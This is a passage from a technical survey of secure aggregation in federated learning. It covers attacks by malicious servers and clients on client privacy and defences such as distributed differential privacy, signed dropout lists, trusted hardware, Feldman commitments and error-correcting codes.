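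A server may not need to know who took part in each round to recover individual updates. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) treated the sums from many rounds as a system of equations in which both the individual updates and the participant lists are unknown. They narrowed down the possible lists using statistics that operators often collect to monitor devices, such as how many times each phone trained in the last ten rounds.

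With enough rounds, they identified exactly which clients participated, for up to 1,024 simulated clients. They also did so in most settings when they tested federated averaging with 100 clients over 200 rounds. The clients' updates varied between rounds, so the attack recovered each client's average update.

Lam and colleagues then tried to reconstruct training images. They measured quality by PSNR, which is higher the closer an image is to the original. An attack on a single client's gradient scored 36.5, while the same attack on a sum of 32 gradients scored only 6.1. When they first separated the sum into individual gradients, the reconstructions were as good as in the single-client attack.

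In these main experiments, the server kept the model fixed over many rounds, which a server that follows the training procedure would not do. The experiments therefore show what a server with somewhat more control can do. Lam and colleagues suggest collecting fewer device statistics or adding noise to them, and adding noise to the updates themselves.

An attacker may not need complete updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports attacks that infer properties of a particular client's data from the sums. Guesses about training records were more accurate when the attacker separated only the update features its model uses than when it separated the entire updates.

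### Keeping clients in fixed batches

To prevent such comparisons, So and colleagues propose dividing the clients into fixed batches of T and having either all or none of a batch's members participate in each round. With eight clients in batches of two, for example, a round might include clients 1, 2, 5 and 6, but never client 1 without client 2. However many sums the server combines, it can at best isolate the sum of one whole batch. So and colleagues prove that any selection method with this guarantee must use such batches.

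The drawback is that one unavailable client rules out its entire batch. The table shows this for So and colleagues' example of 120 clients, 12 of whom should take part in each round. The last column applies their formula with each client unavailable 30% of the time. If too few batches are complete, the server skips the round.

| Batch size T | Possible sets of participants | Average participants per round |
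|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | about 10¹⁶ | 12.0 |
| 3 | about 91,000 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 4,060 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 190 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.6 |

So et al. found that, on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, selecting clients in batches of three, four or six gave about the same accuracy as selecting them at random. Batches of 12 gave the lowest accuracy because many rounds had too few clients.

However, the sum of a small batch of three or four updates hides each one much less well than the sums of 60 to 90 that Ngo and colleagues studied. If all but one member of a batch collude with the server, they can also subtract their own updates from the sum to reveal the remaining member's update.

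### The privacy parameter

Differential privacy, which Google uses for its keyboard models, also covers combinations of outputs from different rounds. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) gives the exact definition for the version that protects all of a user's data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ only in whether they include one particular user. A randomised training procedure $A$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible outputs,

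$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

The *privacy parameter* ε limits how much a user's presence can change the probability of any result. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, often around one in 100,000.

Suppose δ is 0 and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a person took part. With ε = 0.1, no output can raise that estimate above 52%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 7 it is 99.9%, which is hardly any protection.

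The same parameters can measure how weak a plain sum's privacy guarantee is. For the census data, Ngo and colleagues found that δ would have to be above 0.1 even with ε = 7. They measured a slightly different guarantee, which compares any two updates a client might send.

### Adding noise in small pieces

The noise for differential privacy can come from the server or from the clients. If the server adds it to the sum, a curious server has already seen the exact sum. If each client adds enough noise to protect its update on its own, the total noise is much larger than necessary. In *distributed differential privacy*, each client adds only a little noise, and because the server sees only the sum, the combined noise protects every client.

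If each of N clients adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation $\sqrt{N}\,\sigma$.

The noise must consist of whole numbers, like the updates. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) uses noise from the *discrete Gaussian*, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers.

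1. It shrinks the update if its length exceeds a limit c, so that no client can influence the sum too much.
2. It rescales the update and applies a public random rotation, which spreads large entries over the whole vector. This makes it less likely that the sum overflows at any position.
3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the result is right on average. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise. If rounding makes the vector too long, the client tries again.
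4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise to every entry and takes the remainder.

The clients then run any secure aggregation protocol on the results. The server undoes the rotation and scaling but cannot remove the noise.

The proof has to deal with the fact that the sum of several discrete Gaussians is not itself a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues show that the difference is tiny once each client's noise typically spans a few whole numbers. They measure privacy by *concentrated* differential privacy, a variant that makes it easier to add up the effects of many rounds. In this variant, the privacy parameter is approximately

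$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}\,\sigma}$$

They also give a formula for converting concentrated differential privacy to the standard definition. When δ is 1 in 100,000, a concentrated ε of 1 corresponds to a standard ε of at most 5.3.

### The cost in accuracy

Kairouz and colleagues compared their method with a trusted server that adds ordinary Gaussian noise to the exact sum. When estimating averages of vectors, their method came close to the trusted server's accuracy with 16 bits per entry. They also report good results under strict privacy limits when training models on handwritten characters and on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Distributing the noise therefore reduces accuracy only slightly compared with adding it centrally.

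The noise can still be large compared with the sum of the updates. In the approximation above, the noise in each entry has standard deviation c/ε, so its typical length over $d$ entries is $c\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$, while the sum is at most $Nc$ long. With a million parameters and ε = 1, the noise is ten times as long as the largest possible sum for 100 clients, the same length for 1,000, and a tenth as long for 10,000. Training can tolerate a fair amount of noise because it partly averages out over the rounds, but small federations need far more noise relative to the sum than large ones for the same privacy.

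Privacy is harder to protect over many rounds of training. In concentrated differential privacy, the squares of the ε values add up, so 100 rounds with ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 1. This total bounds everything the server can learn by comparing the rounds, so noise is a more general remedy than fixed batches. The total is lower if each client takes part in only a few randomly chosen rounds.

*On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning with Multiple Local Steps* (2024) extends the calculation to federated averaging, where clients can add noise at each local training step. Under certain assumptions, the noise from all clients counts towards privacy at every step, even though the server adds up the updates only once, at the end of the round.

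### When some of the noise is missing

If a client drops out before uploading, its noise is missing from the sum, so the remaining clients are protected by less noise than the designer planned. The table applies Kairouz and colleagues' formulas to a round for 100 clients with c = 1 and σ = 0.1, ignoring the small effect of rounding. The last column uses δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Clients whose noise counts | Concentrated ε | Standard ε, at most |
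|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.3 |
| 90 | 1.05 | 5.6 |
| 70 | 1.20 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 7.8 |

A few dropouts have little effect on ε, because it depends on the square root of the number of clients. Colluding clients have the same effect as dropouts, since they know their own noise and can subtract it, so Kairouz and colleagues count only trustworthy clients in their theorem.

To maintain a privacy guarantee in every round, the operator has to plan for the smallest number of honest clients the protocol allows. In the SecAgg example with 500 clients and a threshold of 334, that number is 168. Each client then has to add about 1.7 times as much noise as it would if all 500 were certain to be honest and finish the round. If all 500 are honest and finish, the sum contains about 1.7 times as much noise as necessary.

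## What a malicious server can do

A curious server learns only what the protocol reveals to it. A malicious server can do more, because in single-server protocols it relays the clients' messages, reports who has dropped out, chooses who takes part, sends out the model and announces the result. Researchers have published defences against misuse of each of these powers, but nearly all the defences depend on something outside the protocol, such as a trustworthy register of clients.

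### Fake clients

In SecAgg, a client knows the other participants only by the public keys the server forwards. A malicious server could generate all those keys itself. The client would then split its personal seed and its mask key among participants who don't exist, and the server would hold every share. This is called a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many.

Bonawitz and colleagues use a *public key infrastructure*, a trusted register of everyone's keys, to stop the server from tampering with messages between clients. Each client first registers a public key that others can use to check its signatures, and no party can register a key for another. In every round, each client signs its Diffie–Hellman keys, and the other clients check these signatures before they send any shares. After that, the server can only withhold messages between clients, not add, change or swap them.

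Without a register, the server needs to be honest only when it first forwards the clients' keys. This protects clients against an intruder who takes over the server later in the round, but not against an operator who planned the attack from the start.

The register shows that each key has an owner, but not that the owner is a real person with a phone. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that a server can register fake devices before training begins. They consider this realistic because Google researchers once added 189 such devices to the real training system for the company's keyboard as part of a research project. Boenisch and colleagues expect the cost to deter all but well-funded attackers. They also worry about employees, since two or three people can often approve a change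 to a company's code.

If all the other clients in a round are fake, the server can subtract their updates from the sum and read the real client's update. Making clients prove that they trained correctly does not help, because the fake ones can train correctly too and the server still knows what to subtract.

Distributed differential privacy also becomes weaker, because only the real client's noise still protects its update. In a round planned for 100 clients, this makes the privacy parameter ε about ten times as large as intended.

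### Lying about dropouts

Even with registered keys, the server can lie about who has dropped out. For each of the other clients, an honest SecAgg client reveals a share of either the mask key or the personal seed, never both. But the server could tell some clients that client 3 has uploaded and others that it has not. If the server collected t shares of both client 3's mask key and its personal seed, it could remove both of client 3's masks.

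The version of SecAgg for malicious servers therefore adds a consistency check between the upload and the removal of the masks.

1. The server sends every remaining client the list of clients whose uploads have arrived.
2. Each client makes sure that the list has at least t names, signs it and returns the signature. An honest client signs only one list per round.
3. The server forwards the signatures. A client releases its shares only if at least t clients have signed the same list that it received.

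To get two conflicting lists accepted, the server needs t signatures on each, or 2t in total. Suppose c of the n clients collude with the server. The honest clients sign once each and the colluding ones can sign both lists, so the server can collect at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures. The attack is therefore impossible if

$$2t > n + c$$

With nine clients and a threshold of 5, the server needs ten signatures, five on each of two lists. If no client colludes with it, it can get only nine. One colluding client can supply the tenth by signing both lists, while four honest clients sign one list and four sign the other. With a threshold of 7, the server would need 14 signatures but could get only 11 with two colluding clients.

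If the server acts alone, the threshold must be more than half the number of clients, which means at least 251 out of 500. Two clients colluding with the server would defeat that threshold. To protect against collusion, Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold of 334, just over two thirds. The server would then need 668 signatures for two lists, but with 166 colluding clients it could get only 666.

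*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same limit by counting shares instead of signatures. Once at least 2t − n clients collude, the server can find two separate groups of honest clients, each large enough to complete a set of t shares. A high threshold therefore already stops the server from recovering both secrets of one client. The signed list is still necessary because the server could otherwise send different lists to different clients and combine their answers to recover more secrets than any single list would allow.

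The check does not stop the server from sending every client the same false list. The server can leave out clients who did upload, as long as at least t remain on the list. The sum is then guaranteed to include at least t − c honest clients.

This freedom also makes the security proof harder, because the simulator must generate the honest clients' uploads before the server reveals which of them it will leave out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore prove security in the *random oracle model*, which treats a hash function as a perfectly random function whose outputs the simulator can set afterwards.

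The guarantee is weaker with sparse masks. Ma and colleagues calculate that if 20% of 5,000 clients are corrupt and another 20% drop out, a malicious server can learn two separate sums over different groups of clients in SecAgg+, but only one sum, which includes at least 60% of the clients, in Flamingo.

Flamingo requires that corrupt and missing decryptors together make up less than a third of the group, and OPA and the stricter version of DisAgg use the same rule for their committees. This is enough because more than two thirds of the members are then both honest and online. They can reach a two-thirds threshold without the corrupt members, and two conflicting sets cannot both reach it.

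### Choosing who takes part

These thresholds limit the proportion of colluding clients in a round, but the server normally picks the participants. Jiang and colleagues give the example of 100,000 clients of whom 99% are honest. The remaining 1,000 could fill a round, which typically has a few hundred participants.

A smaller group of colluders can still weaken distributed differential privacy. Jiang and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of training on handwritten characters, with 70 of 700 clients in each round. When 40% of the participants were dishonest and added no noise, the privacy loss reached ε = 11.8, exceeding the intended limit of 6.

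The Lotto system lets clients select themselves with a *verifiable random function*. Each client combines its secret key with public information about the round to get a random-looking number, which determines whether it takes part. The client also produces a proof that it computed the number correctly, which others can check with its public key. Nobody else can predict the number, and the client cannot choose it.

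The server could still try to bias the selection by withholding messages or sending false ones, so the participants also check the most important messages. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with these checks, the proportion of dishonest participants stays close to that in the whole population. In the example with 100,000 clients, a round of 500 would include about five dishonest ones. Rounds took less than 10% longer than with unprotected selection.

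Many training systems prioritize clients with fast phones or useful data, qualities that other clients cannot verify. In Lotto, the server may exclude a small fraction of poor candidates, and participants are then chosen at random from the rest. A dishonest server can exclude honest clients at this step, but Jiang and colleagues prove that the server gains little by doing so.

Lotto cannot reduce the proportion of fake devices below that of the population it draws from. If the server has registered as many fake devices as there are real ones, about half of the devices in each round will be fake. The defence works only if registering a device is difficult or expensive, which depends on who runs the register.

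Committee members need the same protection, because they hold shares from many clients. Mehmood and colleagues require a random beacon against a malicious server, which makes the committee draw fair. But in DisAgg the committee is drawn from the clients that the server has already selected for the round, so if the server fills that list with fake clients, a fair draw still produces a corrupt committee.

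### Different models for different clients

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a server can bypass secure aggregation without breaking any of the protocol's rules. Security proofs treat the clients' updates as fixed inputs, but in federated learning each update depends on the model the client received, which the server controls.

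In the first attack, the server sends one client the normal model and sends all the others an altered version that makes their updates zero. If three clients would normally contribute 5, 12 and 20, the altered model turns the last two into 0, and the sum is 5. The server learns the first client's update even though the aggregation protocol worked correctly. The attack takes one round and works with any number of clients.

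The other clients can easily notice that their gradients are all zero. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these clients should refuse to upload, which would leave too few participants to finish the round.

Their second attack is harder to notice. It suppresses only a tiny part of the other clients' updates (two parameters in their tests, less than 0.001% of the network). The server uses the same two parameters in the target's update to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain photo was in the target's training batch. Ordinary gradients contain more zeros as training continues, so two extra zeros do not stand out.

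Pasquini and colleagues tested this attack on three photo collections. For batches of up to 128 photos, the server correctly determined whether a given photo was in the batch about 99% of the time, and more than 96% of the time in the worst case. Every error was a false alarm caused by photos that resembled the one the server was looking for.

Boenisch and colleagues combined an altered model with fake clients. The altered model makes more of the target's training examples appear separately in the target's update, and the fake clients let the server isolate that update. In a simulated round with 50 participants who each trained on 20 images, the server could extract 95% of the target's images individually when the other 49 participants were all fake. Only the target's own noise obscured those images. The server could separate fewer images as more real clients took part. The attack also recovered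 text from film reviews.

The noise blurs some examples less than others. Clients limit the total length of the gradient before adding noise, but a few neurons can still have large gradients if the others are small. The server recovers clearer images from those neurons.

Distributed noise gives better protection against Pasquini and colleagues' attacks, because the other clients are real and still add their share of the noise, so the sum contains all the planned noise. But the server knows that any data it finds in the sum came from the target, which it could not tell from an ordinary sum.

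### Checking the model

Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to make sure all clients received the same model. In the first, each client signs the model or a hash of it, and the server passes the signatures on to the other clients. If any client received a different model, the others see this and stop. Sharing signatures normally requires an extra exchange of messages, though SecAgg can combine it with the exchange of keys.

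The second method makes the pairwise masks depend on the model. Two clients generate their common mask from their shared seed and the model each received. If the models are identical, the masks cancel as usual. If they differ, client 1 might add 61 while client 2 subtracts 17, which leaves 44 in the sum. Real masks are long random-looking vectors, so what remains hides the sum completely. This method needs no extra messages.

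Both methods rely on registered keys, because a server that can impersonate clients can also fake their agreement. They don't suit asynchronous training, in which clients deliberately work from different versions of the model. They also don't stop a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone, which is all that Boenisch and colleagues' attack requires.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), a later scheme, moves the comparison to additional servers. Each client computes a *message authentication code*, a short check value that depends on a secret key, for the model it received and sends the code to a small group of intermediate servers. The scheme detects inconsistent models as long as at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest. Sultan and colleagues report that Flamingo can also detect inconsistent models.

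Recognising a harmful model that everyone has received is harder, and Boenisch and colleagues argue that a client has no foolproof way of doing so. A phone sees the model only in the occasional rounds it joins and doesn't know the other clients' data, so it cannot tell which changes came from honest training. Boenisch and colleagues suggest publishing every version of the model so that the server cannot alter it later. Publishing makes manipulation easier to investigate, but does not show that a version is harmless.

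*Hear No Evil* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that altered models inevitably contain traces of the manipulation and that clients should look for them before training. It also describes research on such detection as surprisingly scarce, so an operator cannot yet rely on detection.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) limits what the server can gain from an altered model. The server sees an entry of the sum only if at least t honest clients contributed a nonzero value to it. If a manipulated model makes every client except the target contribute zero, the entry stays hidden. The guarantee holds even if the server also sends forged messages.

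However, the server and the decryptors learn which entries of each client's update are non-zero. In the keyboard example from the beginning, those positions reveal which words a person has typed. The method would therefore need additional protection in that case, but it may suit models whose non-zero positions reveal less.

### Manipulated messages

A malicious server has another way to learn a client's update in protocols where each client sends a single message. The server adds up the encrypted messages, and a committee or group of servers decrypts the total. If the server passed on one client's encrypted update instead of the total, the committee or group would decrypt that update for it. *Mario* (Nguyen, Lepoint and Trieu) identifies this risk in designs based on encrypted sums, so its servers check that a message is a sum of the clients' messages before decrypting it.

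*TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) argues that two earlier one-message protocols, Willow and OPA, lack what it calls *input soundness*, the property that the server cannot manipulate the clients' encrypted inputs. It argues that they therefore offer differential privacy at best, instead of hiding everything except the sum. This is a serious criticism of OPA, which has a version designed for malicious servers.

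In TACITA, each client signs its input. The signatures are homomorphic, so the server can combine many clients' signatures into one short signature that is valid only for the correct combination of their inputs. Each client's communication stays the same size however many clients take part, and clients can drop out without causing the round to fail. However, TACITA needs a public key infrastructure, which, like SecAgg's register, shows who signed an input but not whether the signer is a genuine client.

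### False sums

A protocol can keep every update private and still give the wrong result. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), which presents a system for privately answering statistical queries, notes that single-server protocols typically don't guarantee a correct sum against a malicious server. The server is the only source of the result, so it can report any number.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* lists several possible motives for falsifying the sum, though an operator who wants a good model has little reason to do so. A server might skip part of the work to save money, plant a hidden flaw in the model, or return a manipulated result that makes the next updates reveal more.

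In that protocol, clients check the sum with *linear tags*. They all hold the same secret list of random numbers, one for each entry of the update. Each client multiplies every entry by the corresponding number and adds the results to get its tag. The servers add the tags using secret sharing. Because the calculation is linear, the sum of the tags must equal the tag of the summed update.

For example, take the secret numbers 3 and 7 and work modulo 97.

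| | First entry | Second entry | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 + 56 = 71 |
| Client 2 | 12 | 3 | 36 + 21 = 57 |
| Correct sum | 17 | 11 | 51 + 77 = 128, remainder 31 |
| False sum | 18 | 11 | 54 + 77 = 131, remainder 34 |

The two clients' tags add up to 128, which also leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 97, so the correct sum passes and the false one fails. A server that doesn't know the secret numbers can only guess how to adjust the tag. Its guess would succeed about once in 100 attempts here, and almost never with a large modulus.

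A tag is one number regardless of the model's size, and checking a sum with 20,000 entries takes a client 9.5 milliseconds. The clients also generate the model's starting parameters from two random seeds, one from each server, so neither server can plant a flaw in them.

The check fails if the two servers collude. It also fails if a server colludes with a client, because every client knows the secret numbers. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a group of banks or hospitals that know each other, but a poor one for an app that anyone can install.

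Designing such checks has proved difficult. According to the paper on linear tags, one earlier scheme, VerSA, has known problems, and researchers have broken the security of another, VOSA. A check value can also leak information. If a client publishes a hash that depends only on its update, anyone can test guesses against it and could discover the update if it has only a few plausible values.

Pasquini and colleagues point out the more basic limitation that clients gain nothing from verifying the sum if the server can then send them a different model, as it can in ordinary federated averaging. To prevent this, clients have to compute the new model themselves from the verified sum.

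Multiple servers can check each other. Xu and colleagues give each share to two of their three servers, so a single dishonest server cannot change a share without contradicting another server's copy. Each server reconstructs the update, computes the new model and exchanges a hash of the model with the others. A mismatch shows that someone has cheated.

### Several dishonest aggregators

Detecting a false result does not produce the correct one, and a server can also cause trouble by stopping. Researchers often call such servers *Byzantine*, but Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026) warn in *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* that the word has several meanings. Some papers use it for attackers who want to read private updates, others for those who falsify the sum or sabotage the model. In distributed systems research, it covers any behaviour, including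 silence. A protocol that is secure against Byzantine servers in one sense may therefore not be secure against them in another.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. The others may collude with each other and with clients, drop selected updates, or send back a false model. The protocol must detect a server that drops updates and prevent it from learning anything by doing so, but the round may then produce no model.

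Nguyen and colleagues designed Mario to produce a correct result in every round. Its servers hold Shamir shares of a decryption key, and the clients encrypt their updates with the matching public key. Fewer than t dishonest servers cannot decrypt anything. If fewer than half of the servers are dishonest, the honest ones can also finish the calculation correctly, and clients accept the result that a majority of servers support. As in the direct protocol, a higher threshold protects the updates better but lets fewer servers block the result.

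Nguyen and colleagues report that Mario is 3.4 times as fast as ELSA and 283 times as fast as Prio+, an extension of Prio. The protocol assumes that the servers have a broadcast channel on which nobody can send different messages to different recipients. It also assumes that the attacker controls the same servers throughout. The servers can soften this second assumption by replacing their key shares from time to time, so that any shares stolen earlier become useless.

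Reliable broadcast often requires servers to reach agreement, which can stall when messages take unpredictably long to arrive. Del Pozzo and colleagues avoid this by dividing the clients into clusters, each with one server as its coordinator. The coordinators may end a round with slightly different models. A verifiable random procedure reassigns the clients to coordinators every round, so these differences even out over time and no dishonest coordinator can keep excluding the same client.

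To give slow clients a fairer chance, servers are also more likely to include a client that has been silent in recent rounds. This keeps fast clients from dominating the model and using up more of their privacy budget. In tests on MNIST, replicating the server did not noticeably affect performance or privacy, but MNIST is a very easy task, and differences between coordinators might harm larger models more.

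All these protocols need several independent operators, which were already hard to find for Divvi Up's two servers.

### Trusted hardware

An operator with a single server can instead run the aggregation in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of the processor. According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack*, this hardware keeps the program's data secret, prevents outsiders from interfering with the calculation, and can prove to a distant device which program it is running. A phone checks this proof, called *remote attestation*, before sending any data.

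1. The operator publishes the program, ideally as open source, with a hash of the version that will run.
2. When the program starts, the hardware measures what it has loaded and signs a statement that contains this measurement and usually a public key for the program.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash. It also makes sure that the program's settings are acceptable.
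4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts its data so that only this program can read it.

Eichner and colleagues extend the check to all the software that runs inside the protected environment, starting with the firmware that boots it. Outside reviewers can confirm that the measurement matches a particular version of the published code. The phone gets this evidence from the server it is checking, but the server cannot forge it without the hardware's signing key.

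This approach, which Google and Meta have adopted, can prevent the server from misreporting dropouts or sums, because the phone can verify which program will do the adding. It can also prevent the server from altering the model if the protected program handles the model.

Trusted hardware does not by itself prevent fake clients, because a correct program will still add one real update to 99 fake ones. Boenisch and colleagues therefore argue that the aggregation step should always add enough noise to protect each person, whoever else takes part. In 2023, they expected a cryptographic protocol for this to be impractical for large models. A program in trusted hardware can add the noise with little overhead, and a phone can verify that the program will do so.

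In exchange, users have to trust the maker of the processor, who controls the signing keys. They also have to trust that the hardware does not leak secrets, which attackers can sometimes infer from *side channels* such as timing or patterns of memory use. Publishing the code protects users only if somebody competent reads it.

Boenisch and colleagues observe that the software on the phone is usually proprietary and that its developer is often the company that runs the server. Such a company could cheat by shipping an app that skips the attestation check. Boenisch and colleagues therefore recommend open-source clients and advise people to take part only if they trust the server or can add enough noise on their own device, although the noise makes the model less accurate.

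Some recent systems rely on fewer hardware guarantees. *ExclaveFL* (Guo and Paverd, 2024) uses environments that guarantee only that a program runs unaltered. These environments contain no software-managed secrets for a side channel to leak. The hardware signs a record of each step in the training, from data preparation to the finished model. These records can be used to verify claims about how the participants trained the model, but hiding the updates from the server is a separate task.

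*SCALE-FL* (Brody, Januszewicz and colleagues, 2026) combines the clients' updates with a cryptographic protocol, so the trusted hardware receives only their sum, to which it adds noise for differential privacy. The protocol doesn't need to store a key for each client, and Brody and colleagues report an overhead of 1% compared with unprotected training. If the hardware leaked, an attacker would see the exact sum but no individual update.

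## Detecting wrong shares and harmful updates

Even with an honest server, clients and share-holders can spoil the result in three ways:

- A client can deal *inconsistent shares*, which do not all lie on one polynomial of degree less than t. Different sets of share-holders then recover different sums.
- A share-holder can return a wrong total.
- A client can correctly share a *harmful update*, which makes the model less accurate or plants a hidden flaw in it.

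Protocols can use polynomial arithmetic to detect inconsistent shares and wrong totals, but harmful updates are much harder to detect because they are valid inputs to the protocol.

### Testing shares with random polynomials

In the earlier example with p = 97 and t = 2, client 3 shared the secret 20 as 31, 42 and 53. Suppose the client sends share-holder 3 the number 60 instead of 53. Share-holder 3 cannot detect the error on its own, because any number from 0 to 96 can be a valid share.

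Benaloh's paper on adding shares includes a test for wrong shares, based on an observation by Oded Goldreich. If one polynomial has degree less than t and another has degree t or more, their sum also has degree t or more. A client can therefore prove that its polynomial is valid by revealing only its sums with random polynomials.

1. The client publishes encrypted shares of its polynomial.
2. It also publishes encrypted shares of, say, 100 random polynomials of degree less than t.
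3. The share-holders pick a random subset of the 100.
4. The client opens the polynomials in the subset, and everyone checks their degree.
5. The client adds its own polynomial to each of the others and opens only the sums. Everyone checks the degree of these too.

The encryption allows anyone to add encrypted numbers, so the client cannot open a sum that differs from what it published.

For example, one of the random polynomials might have the shares 78, 51 and 24. Adding client 3's valid shares gives 12, 93 and 77, which lie on a line modulo 97. With the false share 60, the last number is 84 and they no longer lie on a line. The client could hide this by changing 24 to 17, but then the random polynomial's own shares would not lie on a line, and the share-holders would notice if they asked to see those alone. If they toss a coin to choose between seeing the random shares alone and seeing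 the sums, each check catches a cheating client half the time. The chance that a cheating client passes all 100 checks is $2^{-100}$.

An honest client reveals nothing about its secret, because adding a random polynomial to a fixed one gives a random polynomial. But the client has to publish about 100 times as much data and stay online to respond to the share-holders' choice.

### Feldman's commitments

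*Verifiable secret sharing* schemes let share-holders check their shares. *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) removed the need for the client to answer share-holders during this check. When the client sends the shares, it also publishes a *commitment* to each coefficient of the polynomial, a value that fixes the coefficient without directly revealing it.

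The commitments use a second, larger prime P, chosen so that p divides P − 1, and a public number g whose powers modulo P repeat after exactly p steps. (Feldman's original arithmetic differs slightly.) For the polynomial $q(x) = s + a_1 x + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1}$, the client publishes

$$C_0 = g^{s}, \quad C_1 = g^{a_1}, \quad \dots, \quad C_{t-1} = g^{a_{t-1}} \pmod P$$

Share-holder $i$ accepts its share $q(i)$ if

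$$g^{q(i)} = C_0 \cdot C_1^{\,i} \cdot C_2^{\,i^2} \cdots C_{t-1}^{\,i^{t-1}} \pmod P$$

The equation holds for a valid share because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, and the exponents on the right add up to $s + a_1 i + \dots + a_{t-1} i^{t-1}$, which is the share. The published values determine a single polynomial, so all shares that pass the test lie on it.

With p = 97, P = 389 and g = 16 would work. Client 1's polynomial, 5 + 30x, has the commitments 16⁵ = 221 and 16³⁰ = 262 modulo 389. Share-holder 2 received the share 65, and it checks that 16⁶⁵ and 221 × 262² are equal modulo 389. Both are 102. If the share were falsely given as 66, the first value would be 16⁶⁶ = 76, and the check would fail.

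In exchange, the secret is no longer safe against unlimited computing power, since anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover it from $C_0$. Even with an ordinary computer, an attacker can find a short secret, such as one entry of an update, by testing guesses against the commitment. Long random seeds and keys are too hard to guess this way. Feldman protects short secrets by hiding them in the hard-to-predict part of a large random number.

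All share-holders must also see the same commitments. Feldman assumes a broadcast channel, which the share-holders can replace with an agreement protocol if fewer than a third of them are faulty.

### Checking a summed share

When share-holders add their shares, anyone can multiply the corresponding commitments to get the commitments to the summed polynomial.

| | Polynomial modulo 97 | Commitment to the secret | Commitment to the coefficient of x |
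|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5 + 30x | 221 | 262 |
| Client 2 | 12 + 50x | 58 | 325 |
| Client 3 | 20 + 11x | 365 | 344 |
| Sum of polynomials, product of commitments | 37 + 91x | 67 | 289 |

Share-holder 2's correct total is 25. It passes the check because 16²⁵ and 67 × 289² are both 142 modulo 389. If share-holder 2 returned 26 instead, the check would fail because 16²⁶ is 327 modulo 389, and everyone would know that share-holder 2 was wrong.

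*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to a group of servers or devices called aggregators. Each client splits one secret key into shares for the aggregators only once, and uses the key to generate a fresh mask in every round. As in OPA, each aggregator adds its shares of the participants' keys, and the aggregators combine these totals to recover the sum of the keys, which gives the sum of the masks. Before using an aggregator's total, the others check it against the product of the clients' commitments.

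This check adds little data for short keys but would add a lot for whole updates, because the client needs t commitments for every polynomial. Liu and colleagues use 2,048-bit numbers in their tests. At that size, with a threshold of t = 3 and a separate polynomial for each of a million entries, the commitments alone would take 768 MB.

### Correcting wrong totals

Share-holders can also correct wrong totals without any commitments, as long as there are enough correct ones. The values of a polynomial of degree less than t at n points form a *Reed–Solomon code*, a type of error-correcting code. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than t − 1 points, so their lists of n values differ in at least n − t + 1 places. If few enough of the values are wrong, only the true polynomial fits the rest well enough. The number of wrong totals that the recipient can correct is

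$$\left\lfloor \frac{n - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

With n = 7 and t = 3, error correction can fix up to two wrong totals. Suppose the summed polynomial is 37 + 10x + 4x² modulo 97, and share-holders 2 and 5 return wrong totals.

| Share-holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 51 | 73 | 6 | 44 | 90 | 47 | 12 |
| Returned total | 51 | 80 | 6 | 44 | 13 | 47 | 12 |

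The true polynomial matches five of the returned totals. Any other polynomial of degree at most 2 can match at most four, two of the five correct totals and both wrong ones. The recipient therefore looks for the polynomial that matches five and gets the sum, 37, from it. With three wrong totals, a false polynomial could match five and the true one only four, so the recipient might accept a wrong sum. Efficient decoding algorithms find the right polynomial without trying every combination of totals.

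Missing totals use up some of this capacity. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024), in *RFLPA*, give a condition that, in terms of the threshold t, allows S missing and E wrong totals if

$$S + 2E + t \le n$$

A wrong total uses up twice as much redundancy as a missing one because the recipient does not know which total is wrong. With seven share-holders and a threshold of 3, the recipient can correct two wrong totals, but only one if a share-holder drops out. Commitments let the recipient discard any total that fails the check and treat it as missing. The recipient could then tolerate four wrong totals from the same seven share-holders.

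Liu and colleagues use this redundancy in a second version of Aion, in which the aggregators publish shares of the total mask instead of the total key. Tolerating f malicious aggregators requires at least 3f + 1 aggregators in total and a threshold of f + 1. For f = 2, the minimum is seven aggregators and the threshold is 3, as in the example. An honest aggregator then accepts a mask only if five values fit.

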